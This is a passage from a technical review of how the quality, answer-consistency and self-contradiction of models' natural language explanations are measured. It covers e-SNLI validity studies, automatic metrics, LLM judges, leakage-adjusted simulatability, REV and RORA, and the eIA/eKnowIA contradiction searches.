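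Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, set a stricter test. They sampled e-SNLI pairs with the label "entailment" and asked whether the hypothesis follows logically from the premise and the explanation together. Trained annotators translated the sentences into formal logic before deciding. The results for e-SNLI were:

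| | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Valid, with nothing redundant | 31.37% |
| Valid, but with something redundant | 31.37% |
| Invalid, but valid if one adds a plausible premise | 17.65% |
| Logical error | 9.80% |
| No discernible argument | 9.80% |

"A violin is an instrument" is in the first group because it links a woman playing the violin to a woman playing an instrument. The redundant explanations mostly repeated the hypothesis. For example, when the premise was that four people are bandaging a head wound and the hypothesis was that people are bandaging an injured head, the explanation was "People are bandaging an injured head wound." e-ViL instructs raters not to accept restatements like this, but a similarity metric would give a model a higher score for producing one.

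Of the e-SNLI explanations, 37.25% were invalid. The paper's headline finding that most explanations are invalid is an average over e-SNLI and two science question datasets, both of which had higher rates of invalid explanations. Even the e-SNLI figure overstates the problem for everyday purposes, because people normally leave out premises that the listener can supply. About a fifth of the e-SNLI explanations had a logical error or no discernible argument, and the other invalid ones only left out premises. The estimate is also rough, because the team describes a sample of 100 explanations per dataset, but the e-SNLI percentages are all multiples of 1/51. They therefore seem to cover only about 50 explanations, which would give a margin of error of around 13 percentage points.

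Even when the references are sound, a model can score poorly because it writes in a different style. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, had four language models explain 840 e-SNLI pairs. Without any examples, GPT-4o mini got a BLEU score of 0.039, or 3.9 on the scale that Jang and colleagues used, where WT5-base got 28.4. The two studies are not strictly comparable, partly because Dhaini and colleagues told the models not to reveal the label. But such a large gap is unlikely to mean that WT5-base, a much smaller and older model, explains better. WT5-base had trained on e-SNLI and learned its phrasing. Showing GPT-4o mini four human examples raised its score to 0.051. BERTScore is less sensitive to phrasing, but it gave all four models between 0.872 and 0.885, a range too narrow to distinguish them well.

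### BARTScore and TIGERScore

Some newer metrics rely more on language models. One of them, BARTScore, still needs a reference. It uses BART, a language model, to estimate how likely the reference text is given the explanation, and how likely the explanation is given the reference. The scores are average log-probabilities, so they are negative, and closer to zero is better. A valid explanation can still score badly if it makes a different point from the reference.

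TIGERScore rates an explanation without comparing it to a reference. It uses a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to find errors, such as inaccuracy or incoherence, and subtracts between 0.5 and 5 points for each. An explanation with no detected errors scores 0.

Automatic scores can disagree with each other. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, used BARTScore and TIGERScore to study quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. When they applied the quantization method AWQ to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, its BARTScore on e-SNLI worsened from −7.68 to −9.91, but its TIGERScore improved from −0.44 to −0.27. Human ratings moved in the same direction as BARTScore, with the explanations' average trustworthiness rating falling from 3.41 to 2.55 out of 5.

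With the 7-billion-parameter version, the raters' average fell from 3.47 to 2.98, but BARTScore hardly changed and TIGERScore did not change at all. The human study used only 30 e-SNLI items, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, neither metric seems safe to use as the only measure of quality.

### Language models as judges

A more flexible approach, called "LLM-as-a-judge", is to give a general-purpose language model the question, answer, explanation and rating instructions. What the judge measures depends on the instructions, which vary a lot. Huang and colleagues asked for ratings of informativeness and clarity from 1 to 7. Wang and colleagues asked for ratings of trustworthiness and coherence from 1 to 5. Dhaini and colleagues used G-Eval, a prompting method for judges, to rate clarity, coherence and structure. Clarity and structure are weak evidence that an explanation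 justifies its answer. For example, "A dirt bike is not a motorbike" is clear and well structured, but false.

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) has the most detailed instructions. It contains 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions, including some from Cos-E and ECQA, each rated by five people. The raters gave an overall score from one to five stars and said which answer the explanation supported. They also assessed whether the explanation was well written, relevant and factually true, whether it contained unnecessary statements, how much new information it added, and whether it showed why the right answer was better than the alternative. The judges received the same guidelines, in most cases word for word.

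GPT-4o did best, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the majority view of the human raters. Agreement varied by question. Any judge's best correlation was 0.93 on contrasting the answers and 0.84 on which answer the explanation supports, but only 0.54 on unnecessary information. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team tried several prompts and kept the one that correlated best with the human ratings.

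An average of 0.72 is far above the 0.293 that BERTScore reached in the e-ViL study, but the tests differed. *ACORN* deliberately mixes good and bad explanations, from Cos-E's garbled ones to careful human-written ones, and large differences in quality are easier to rank. The e-ViL study also included images, which the text metrics did not use.

Brassard and colleagues also tested whether a model judge could replace one human rater. When they swapped a random rater for one of the larger models, agreement within the group mostly stayed the same or rose, so by this measure the judge behaved much like another person. But it was less useful than another person for estimating the majority view of the full group of five. The majority view of three people correlated with the full group's at 0.89, compared with 0.83 for two people and a judge. Adding a judge to three people slightly lowered the correlation.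 The researchers therefore recommend using judges during development or to filter explanations, and people for the final evaluation.

Huang and colleagues found similar agreement between GPT-3.5 and the trained students on human-written explanations, 100 of them from e-SNLI and the rest from datasets about misinformation and hate speech. The Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their order, ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 depending on the dataset and question. The team had first tried Mechanical Turk workers, who agreed so little with each other that their ratings were unusable.

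GPT-3.5's ratings matched the students' better on coarse scales than on fine ones. For the informativeness of e-SNLI explanations, its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, with a maximum of 1) was 0.88 with two levels, low and high, and 0.64 with three. Part of this drop is due to chance, since a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer options. A simple baseline dropped from 0.60 to 0.30, so GPT-3.5's margin over it was no smaller with three levels. But a researcher comparing two good models needs to make fine distinctions, and GPT-3.5 had difficulty matching the students' ratings on the full seven-point scale.

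The quantization study is a harder test, because compressing a model usually changes its explanations only slightly. Wang and colleagues had 48 people rate e-SNLI explanations from 12 versions of Qwen2.5 (three sizes, each at full precision and in three compressed forms). Three model judges, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma3-27B, rated explanations of the same items. None of their ratings correlated significantly with the human ones. The highest correlations for natural language explanations were 0.507 (DeepSeek-R1 on trustworthiness) and 0.498 (GPT-OSS-120B on coherence). Correlations were lower for counterfactual examples, which are edited inputs meant to change the model's answer, and were weak or negative for all three judges.

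The lack of significance is only weak evidence that the judges failed, because the correlations compare average ratings for just 12 model versions and would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant. The correlation of 0.507 is also weak evidence of success, because it depends on one version. DeepSeek-R1 gave 11 of the 12 versions at least 4.73 out of 5 for trustworthiness. The exception was a clearly worse version, the 32-billion-parameter model compressed with AWQ, which people also rated lowest. Without it, the correlation is about −0.25, so DeepSeek-R1's ratings of the other 11 versions did not follow people's. Wang and colleagues suggest that when differences are this small, judges may rely on surface features such as fluency and length.

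Model judges that agree with each other may still disagree with people. Trustworthiness scores from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B correlated at 0.86 with each other, far more closely than either model's scores did with the human ratings.

Other recent studies report better agreement, though mostly on different material. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), judges largely agreed with people on whether 24 explanations of software failures identified the cause and helped with a fix. They agreed less on whether the explanations were brief enough, but the human participants were never unanimous about that. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of judges that is not specific to explanations, found 36 models whose ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.80 or more.

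A judge that always gave one point more than people would correlate perfectly with them but never agree, so *Judge's Verdict* also calculated kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement. Several models still did as well as people. GPT-4.5 had a kappa of 0.806, compared with an average of 0.801 between human annotators. In studies of explanations, however, judges have scored both higher and lower than people. DeepSeek-R1's average trustworthiness ratings in the quantization study ranged from 4.21 to 5, while people's ranged from 2.55 to 3.51. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 usually rated explanations lower than the students did. A judge's score therefore can't simply replace a human score on the same scale.

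Results are weaker on some other tasks. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had LLM judges assess passages that a system had extracted from court documents to explain its predictions. Their agreement with a legal expert was fair at best, and with only 30 documents, even that was statistically unreliable. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on rating the accuracy of summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with human ratings, and a smaller model trained on human ratings reached 0.48. On ratings of AI safety conversations, the trained model led by more, 0.71 to 0.64.

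*XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that a judge's performance also depends on the wording of its prompt and the model used. The judges in these studies are all older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. A judge still needs checking against human ratings of the same kind of explanation, especially when the models being compared are close in quality. NILE and WT5-base were 0.04 apart in Jang and colleagues' human ratings on e-SNLI, and the quantization study suggests that a judge's ranking of two models this close would mean little.

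## How can one test whether an explanation supports the model's answer?

Consistency with the answer is a narrower property than quality, and an explanation can be consistent with a wrong answer. Researchers have tested for consistency by asking a judge whether the explanation supports the answer, by measuring how well an observer can predict the answer from the explanation, and by checking whether the same parts of the input affect both the explanation and the answer.

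### Asking a judge

The most direct test is to show a person or a language model the explanation and the answer, and ask whether the explanation entails the answer, contradicts it, or does neither. This is natural language inference again, with the explanation as the premise.

In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to run this test on two models they had trained to classify hateful posts and explain each decision. Depending on the model, training method and dataset, between 96.4% and 99.6% of the explanations entailed the model's label, and the rest contradicted it. One of the researchers labelled 150 random cases without seeing the judge's decisions and agreed with them almost every time (Cohen's kappa was 0.92).

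A rate this high is easy to reach when explanations restate their labels. One explanation in the study ends by calling the post "an example of implicit hate", and its label was "Implicit Hate". The judge could match the two phrases without checking whether anything else in the explanation supports the label. The kappa for agreement also depends on very few difficult cases, because at the overall rates a random sample of 150 would include only three or four explanations that did not entail their label.

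An explanation can also entail a wrong label. To create training data, Nghiem and colleagues had the models write explanations for labels known to be incorrect. On the HateXplain dataset, the best of the resulting models scored 0.66 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual labels. The models' explanations still entailed the labels the models chose at least 96.4% of the time.

The judge needs the input as well, because some explanations make sense only alongside the question. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained classifiers to recover the correct answer from human explanations. On version 1.11 of Cos-E, a classifier given only the explanation and the answer choices was right 68.6% of the time, and one also given the question was right 80.8% of the time. On e-SNLI, adding the input raised accuracy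 only from 97.7% to 98.7%.

### Predicting the answer from the explanation

A stricter test hides the model's answer and has an observer predict it. The observer makes one prediction from the input alone and another from the input and explanation together. The gain in accuracy measures simulatability:

gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

The answer to predict from an explanation is the one the model gave for the same input, even if that answer is wrong. Predicting the model's answers to new inputs would instead test whether the explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour.

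The gain has an obvious loophole, which researchers call label leakage. If the explanation is "The answer is 'have fun'", an observer will predict the answer perfectly without learning why the model chose it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score, LAS, that limits the effect. Their observer is another language model, T5-Base, which they trained to predict the first model's answers. During training they randomly removed the input or the explanation, so the observer could later make predictions from either one alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation without the input. LAS is the simple average of the gains in the two groups:

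LAS = ½ × (mean gain for leaking explanations + mean gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the observer's accuracy by 30 points. The other 20 mislead the observer and lower its accuracy by 10 points. The plain gain is (0.8 × 30) + (0.2 × −10) = 22 points, but LAS is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points because it weights the two groups equally, regardless of their size.

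This makes LAS sensitive to small groups. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of human explanations in Cos-E and 97% in e-SNLI leak. At 97%, each non-leaking explanation counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined.

Hase and colleagues point out that an explanation can leak the answer without being faulty. The explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" probably leaks the answer "have fun", because an observer with the answer choices could infer the answer from it, but it also gives a reason. The leakage test treats it the same as a bare statement of the answer.

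They used LAS to compare human explanations with those from four arrangements of T5. The table shows LAS, with 95% confidence intervals, and the observer's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation.

| | e-SNLI: LAS | e-SNLI: accuracy | Cos-E: LAS | Cos-E: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4% | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 90.1% |
| One model, explains without using its answer | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 81.1% |
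| One model, explains its answer (like WT5) | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 99.97% | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 92.3% |
| Explanation first, then answer (like CAGE) | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9% | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 82.2% |
| One explanation per possible answer (like NILE) | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8% | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 88.5% |

On Cos-E, the observer predicted the WT5-like model's answers slightly more accurately than it predicted human answers, but the model's LAS was 16 points lower. Judged by accuracy alone, the model's explanations would have looked as good as the human ones. The model that wrote its explanations without using its answer had the lowest scores. Its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer, as one would expect if they often supported a different answer.

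LAS can also detect this kind of mismatch in a single item. For the Cos-E question "When are people buying products more?", the answer was "economic boom", but the human explanation was "being able to use", one of the wrong choices. The observer was right without the explanation and wrong with it, so the item scored −1. But if the observer is already wrong without the explanation, an explanation that argues for another answer scores 0, the same as a harmless explanation of an easy question.

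Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested several scores of this kind in *FRAME*, using e-SNLI and both versions of Cos-E. They used the model's bare answer as the explanation, since nothing could be more consistent with the answer, and then changed the explanation's meaning, which should sharply change a good score. When the observers had learned to predict the model's answers, as in LAS but without its leakage adjustment, the score changed by only 5.2 points on e-SNLI, and by 15.1 and 21.6 points on the two versions of Cos-E. When the observers had learned to predict the correct answers, the scores changed more, by 40.5 to 84.1 points. One likely reason for the small change on e-SNLI is that the observer could already predict most answers from the two sentences alone.

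Chan and colleagues also required a score to rank an explanation that only states the answer above every other explanation, and to stay stable when the model's accuracy on the task changed. None of the existing scores met all three requirements. The ranking requirement also shows a limit of the whole approach, because a perfect measure of consistency would give its top score to a bare answer, which readers would not find useful.

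LAS does not track human quality ratings well. Hase and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate human and generated explanations from 1 to 5, using 200 examples from each dataset. Among Cos-E explanations that leaked the answer, those that corrected the observer's prediction averaged 2.58, while those that made no difference averaged 2.65. The best predictor of the ratings was leakage. Leaking explanations averaged 3.21 on e-SNLI and 2.58 on Cos-E, compared with 3.02 and 2.44 for the others. The differences are small, but they suggest that people prefer explanations that point clearly to one answer. If so, quality ratings already partly measure consistency with the answer.

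A model is also an imperfect substitute for a human observer. When three of the researchers acted as the observer for 600 items, their judgements of leakage correlated with the model's at 0.53, but the item-level LAS scores correlated at only 0.29. Explanations that misled the model often had no effect on a person.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

"Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" restates the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" together with its answer. It supports the answer but does not give a reason. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, designed a score that measures how much an explanation adds to a restatement like this one. They trained two models to predict the answer, one from the restatement alone and one from the restatement and the explanation. REV is the difference between the log-probabilities that they give the answer:

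REV = log *p*(answer | restatement, explanation) − log *p*(answer | restatement)

If the explanation raises the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, REV is ln(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. A score of zero means the explanation leaves the probability unchanged, and a negative score means the explanation lowers it. In principle, an explanation that supports another answer should therefore score below zero.

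For 250 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for commonsense questions, the sign of REV agreed with human annotators 80% of the time on whether the explanation supported the answer. LAS agreed with them 35% of the time, mainly because it gave more than half of the items a score of zero. But GPT-3 had received the correct answers and the explanations were mostly good, so this did little to test whether REV can detect an explanation that supports the wrong answer.

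Chen and colleagues also asked people whether explanations for ECQA questions justified their answers and, if so, how much information they added. The explanations came from four sources: the dataset, a model that received the correct answer, a model that answered before explaining, and a model that explained before answering. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as people did, while LAS reversed the last two.

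The average REV of the human explanations was 0.794 on ECQA, 0.242 on Cos-E and 0.075 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI score to explanations that merely follow a template such as "A implies B". The score may also be low because the explanations had little room to raise it. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that the restatement contains the answer, so a model may be almost certain of the answer before it sees the explanation. If the restatement alone gave the answer a probability of 0.93, even a perfect explanation could add only about 0.07.

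The RORA score is designed to make the observer ignore leaked answers. A small model first finds the words in the explanations that give away the answer. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and the observer trains on all the rewritten versions. Because the correct answer stays the same while the revealing words change, the observer learns not to rely on them. The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the answer when the observer sees the explanation.

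Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. The dataset supplies these facts, which served as human explanations. A good score should hardly change when someone adds "The answer is True" to the facts, and it should be low when that sentence is the whole explanation.

| | Human facts | Facts and answer | Restatement | Answer only |
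|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gain in accuracy | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA behaved as intended. REV scored the bare answer highest, even though it is meant to penalise explanations that add nothing. It also gave the human facts a negative score, which is supposed to mean that they do not support the answer.

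REV's ranking of generated explanations also differed from people's. Human raters scored GPT-4's explanations highest, followed by those from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Flan-T5. RORA and the plain gain gave the same order, and LAS reversed the top two, but REV ranked Flan-T5 first. The comparison covers only four models, but the gaps in the human ratings were large (2.69 for GPT-4 and 0.39 for Flan-T5), so REV's success on ECQA evidently does not carry over to every task.

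RORA's resistance to leakage makes it worse at testing consistency. Suppose a model answers "True" and lists facts that support this, but ends its explanation with "so the answer is False". RORA's observer is trained to ignore statements of the answer, so it would probably miss this conflict, which a reader would notice immediately.

### Do the answer and explanation depend on the same input?

A model could produce an answer and a matching explanation through largely separate processes. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for signs of a connection between the two inside a T5 model that, like WT5, wrote its answer and explanation together.

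Their first test, *robustness equivalence*, adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the input words. If the answer and explanation are connected, they should withstand about the same amount of noise. For the Cos-E question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model kept answering "have fun" with a suitable explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across version 1.0 of Cos-E, answers also deteriorated most between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Results were similar for e-SNLI and the other version of Cos-E.

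The second test is *feature importance agreement*. The researchers found the words that mattered most for the answer using gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each input word would affect an output. They hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words throughout the dataset and trained a new model on what was left. The quality of the explanations fell more than when they hid random words. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation likewise reduced the accuracy of the answers. Both results held on e-SNLI and both versions of Cos-E.

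Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing these tests as necessary for faithfulness, but not sufficient. The noise test seems weaker than the word-hiding test, because heavy noise makes the input unreadable, so even two unconnected models might fail at about the same point. The word-hiding test rules out some kinds of separation between the answer and the explanation, but a question has only a few important words, so even an invented explanation would probably mention them.

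Both tests describe a model's average behaviour, so they can't detect when a particular explanation argues for a different answer from the model's. They measure explanation quality automatically, without human ratings, by how much an explanation helps an observer predict the *correct* answer. An explanation that faithfully supports a wrong answer therefore lowers the score. One of the researchers annotated a small sample by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5% of the time.

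### Explanations of right and wrong answers

If a model supports its wrong answers as well as its right ones, a measure of consistency should give both the same score. Chen and colleagues found roughly this when they applied REV to the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google model, wrote before answering commonsense questions. For each model, the scores were similar whether its answer was right or wrong. LaMDA also supported its answers just as well as GPT-3, with an average REV score of 0.99 compared with 0.92, although it answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 77%.

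Explanations of wrong answers may still differ in content from those of correct ones. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) had DeepSeek-R1 classify news articles, film reviews and short descriptions of things such as companies and albums, and explain its answers. Patil also trained simple classifiers that give each word a weight for or against a label, then counted how many of the five strongest words on each side appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. With one of these classifiers on the news articles, explanations of correct answers mentioned 53.4% of the supporting words and 15.4% of the contradicting ones. For wrong answers, the figures were 47.2% and 24.7%. The pattern was the same on all three datasets.

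Patil interprets this as a sign that explanations of wrong answers contain more evidence against the predicted label. But "supporting" and "contradicting" refer to the simple classifier's label, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose the classifier correctly labels an article "Sports", while DeepSeek-R1 labels it "Business" and uses the word "profits" in its explanation. Patil would count "profits" as contradicting evidence, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer. The results could therefore occur even if DeepSeek-R1's explanations consistently supported its wrong answers.

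Users often want a score that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, especially when they cannot check the answer themselves. *Believing without Seeing* introduces two scores, visual fidelity and contrastiveness, for people who cannot see the image a model is describing. In one example, a model is asked what time of day a photograph shows. The correct answer is "afternoon", but the model answers "noon", citing a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak.

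To calculate visual fidelity, GPT-4o turns the explanation's claims about the image into yes-or-no questions and then answers them by looking at the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which in this case was 0.50. Contrastiveness does not use the image. GPT-4o removes any mention of the possible answers from the explanation, and an inference model estimates how strongly the remaining text entails each one:

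contrastiveness = *P*(text entails the model's answer) / sum of *P*(text entails each possible answer)

The text entailed "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01. Contrastiveness was therefore about 0.98 / 1.71, or 0.57. The explanation mentioned the clock but not the time it showed, so it did little to rule out the afternoon.

The researchers tested the scores on explanations from LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, using 500 questions from each of three datasets. The table shows how much higher the average score was for right answers than for wrong ones. The first row gives the results of a simpler test, which removes the model's answer from the explanation and measures how strongly the rest entails that answer, without considering the alternatives.

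| | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment of the model's answer | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 |
| Visual fidelity × contrastiveness | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

The product of the two scores separated right from wrong answers best on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, and on MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects. It did much worse on VizWiz, where blind and low-vision people ask open-ended questions about their own photographs. There, GPT-4o's explanations had higher contrastiveness for answers marked wrong than for those marked right. Part of the problem was that some valid answers had been marked wrong. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4o's "wrong" answers whose explanations had a visual fidelity above 0.9, and judged 12 of the answers valid.

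On A-OKVQA, the scores also helped people decide which answers to trust. Participants saw the question, answer and explanation, but not the image. When they also saw the product of the two scores, their accuracy at judging the answers rose by 11.1 percentage points, and the rate at which they accepted wrong answers fell by 15.4 points.

Of the two scores, only contrastiveness is suited to detecting an explanation that supports a different answer from the model's. It falls below one half whenever the explanation entails another option more strongly than the one the model chose. Visual fidelity measures only whether the explanation's claims about the image are true, so an explanation can get a perfect score and still support a different option from the model's.

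Two experts also judged 100 explanations for visual fidelity and contrastiveness. Their agreement with the automatic scores was moderate, with kappas of 0.51 and 0.49 for visual fidelity and 0.44 and 0.39 for contrastiveness. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more on contrastiveness (0.46), so the automatic contrastiveness score may match expert judgment nearly as well as one could expect. Because the experts judged these specific properties, their agreement with the scores does not establish that either score would track an overall quality rating such as e-ViL's.

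## How are contradictions between a model's explanations found and counted?

Two explanations can only contradict each other if they are about the same thing, and most questions in a dataset are about different things. Researchers therefore have to find new questions that are likely to produce a contradiction. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues wrote a statement that contradicted one of the model's explanations, then looked for a question that would make the model give that statement as an explanation. Jang and colleagues later made the search much faster and applied it to newer models.

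### The template search

Camburu and colleagues tested their own explanation-first model from 2018, the version with attention, which had given the most correct explanations on e-SNLI. In one of their examples, the premise was "A family walking with a soldier" and the hypothesis was "A group of people strolling." The model answered "entailment" and gave the explanation "A family is a group of people." The search then took five steps:

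1. Split the input into a context, which stays fixed, and a part that can vary. Here the premise is the context and the hypothesis varies.
2. Write statements that contradict the explanation. If an explanation contains "not", the search deletes it. The search also uses a list of 28 sentence templates, sorted by label. "A family is a group of people" fits the entailment template "X is Y". Moving the same X and Y into the contradiction template "X is not Y" gives "A family is not a group of people." Other templates give variants, such as "a family is different than a group of people".
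3. Propose a new input. For this, the team trained a second model to do the task in reverse, so that it reads a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis. From the family premise and "A family is not a group of people", it wrote "A group of people walking down a street."
4. Give the new hypothesis to the original model, with the same premise. The model answered "contradiction" and gave the explanation "A family is not a group of people."
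5. Check whether the new explanation is on the list from step 2. It is, so the search has found a contradiction.

The reverse model doesn't have to be very good. It reproduced the exact original hypothesis for only 32.78% of test items, but a bad guess usually means the search finds no contradiction. The new hypothesis also doesn't have to resemble the original, whereas most adversarial tests make a small change to an input and check whether the answer changes.

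Camburu and colleagues ran the search on the 9,824 test instances of e-SNLI and found 1,044 contradictions. Many were the same pair of explanations reached through different hypotheses, and removing the duplicates left 540 distinct pairs. They then read 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. Most of the unrealistic ones repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." Scaling 540 by 82% gives about 443 pairs, or 4.51% of the number of test instances, which they call the success rate. One instance can lead to several pairs, so this rate is not the share of instances with a contradiction.

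The team also looked for contradictions by hand and found none. They read the explanations for the first 50 test instances, then explanations on three topics where the search had found contradictions: a sample of 20 that mentioned women, all 16 that mentioned snowboarding, and the only one that mentioned a prisoner. Finally, they tried hypotheses that earlier researchers had designed to confuse models. The model's explanation was "Not all birds are a swan" when the premise was about a bird and the hypothesis about a swan, and "A swan is a bird" when they swapped the two words.

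These checks were small, and a single explanation about a prisoner has no other explanation to contradict. Still, the checks suggest that the model rarely contradicted itself on ordinary test questions, and that people would not have noticed most of the 540 pairs without searching for them.

### What eKnowIA changed

The templates took a lot of manual work and suited only e-SNLI. They also missed contradictions that depend on the meaning of a word, such as "talented" and "untalented". Jang and colleagues replaced step 2 of the search with three general rules. They called the result eKnowIA and the older method eIA.

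Two of the rules use ConceptNet, a public knowledge base that stores facts as triplets, such as "dog, DistinctFrom, cat".

- The negation rule deletes "not", as before, but can also add it. To avoid ungrammatical sentences, it adds a negation only to simple sentences of the form "A is B" or "A has B".
- The antonym rule replaces one adjective or adverb with its opposite from ConceptNet. WT5 produced one such pair on Cos-E, explaining that a person who is good at sports is considered "talented" and, with different answer choices, "untalented".
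- The noun rule replaces the last word of the explanation, if it is a noun, with one that ConceptNet lists as an antonym or as distinct. It leaves other nouns alone because the software that identifies parts of speech made more mistakes in the middle of sentences.

For Cos-E, the fixed context is the question and its correct answer, and the reverse model writes two new wrong answers. The correct answer is therefore always available.

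### Success rate and hit rate

Jang and colleagues report two figures for each model:

success rate = test instances with at least one contradiction / all test instances

hit rate = contradictory statements that the model produced / contradictory statements that the search proposed

Counting contradictions can rank models differently from counting the instances that have them. Suppose a search covers 100 test instances and proposes 1,000 contradictory statements for each of two models. Model A produces 10 of these statements, each for a different instance, while Model B produces 20, all for the same four instances.

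| | Instances with a contradiction | Statements produced | Success rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| Model B | 4 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 | 4% | 2% |

Model A looks worse on success rate and Model B on hit rate. Success rate is closer to what a user would want to know, which is how many questions can lead to a contradiction. But it also depends on how many attempts the search makes. If one model writes explanations with more adjectives, the antonym rule proposes more statements for it and has more chances to find a contradiction. Hit rate adjusts for the number of attempts, but it can fall if the search proposes many implausible statements.

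The template search did exactly that when Jang and colleagues ran both methods on WT5-base:

| | Time | Statements proposed | Statements produced | Success rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, template search | 10 days | 24 million | 384 | 2.19% | 0.0016% |
| e-SNLI, eKnowIA | 40 minutes | 88,000 | 1,494 | 12.88% | 1.70% |
| Cos-E, template search | 2.5 days | 5 million | 5 | 0.32% | 0.0001% |
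| Cos-E, eKnowIA | 5 minutes | 11,000 | 13 | 0.95% | 0.12% |

On e-SNLI, the template search generated about 2,400 statements per test instance, while eKnowIA generated about nine. Each statement took roughly 0.03 seconds to test with either method, so eKnowIA was faster almost entirely because it generated fewer. It also found contradictions for nearly six times as many instances, so each of its statements was much more likely to reveal a contradiction.

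The results for Cos-E are less certain. Its test set has 950 questions, so success rates of 0.95% and 0.32% correspond to nine and three questions.

The two e-SNLI searches tested the same model, but one had a success rate of 2.19% and the other 12.88%. A success rate can therefore be interpreted only together with the search that produced it. The 2018 model's 4.51% can't be compared with either figure because it counts distinct pairs rather than instances.

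### Missed and false contradictions

These counts can be treated as lower bounds, since failing to find a contradiction does not prove that the model is consistent. Both searches miss many contradictions because they change only part of the input, while e-SNLI explanations are often general statements like "A dog is an animal", which a model could contradict under any premise.

Both searches also require the new explanation to match a statement on the list. The template search seems to have ignored articles, since one published pair is "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" and "A man is a prisoner". But neither search counts a paraphrase that isn't on the list. If WT5 had written "Dirt bikes and motorbikes are separate kinds of vehicle", eKnowIA would have missed the contradiction with "A dirt bike is a motorbike."

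This is a bigger problem for longer explanations. A model is very unlikely to reproduce a whole paragraph word for word with just one word changed. Jang and colleagues did not test eKnowIA on long texts, because they knew of no suitable datasets with explanations.

The counts can also be too high because some counted pairs are not real contradictions. ConceptNet lists "flower" as distinct from "plant", so eKnowIA could have treated "A rose is a flower" and "A rose is a plant" as contradictory. Jang and colleagues read 3,000 detected contradictions and removed the eight faulty entries they found. They also filtered out pairs in which both explanations contain a negation, such as "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike".

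Some false contradictions evidently remained. In one published example from CAGE, the two explanations are "a stove heats the room" and "a stove heats the outside". In another, one explanation says that hope is the only thing that would cause you to feel hope, and the other says that hope is the only thing that would cause you to feel fear. The second explanation in each pair is odd, but it does not contradict the first. Because the searches found so few contradictions on Cos-E, even a handful of pairs like these would noticeably inflate the count.

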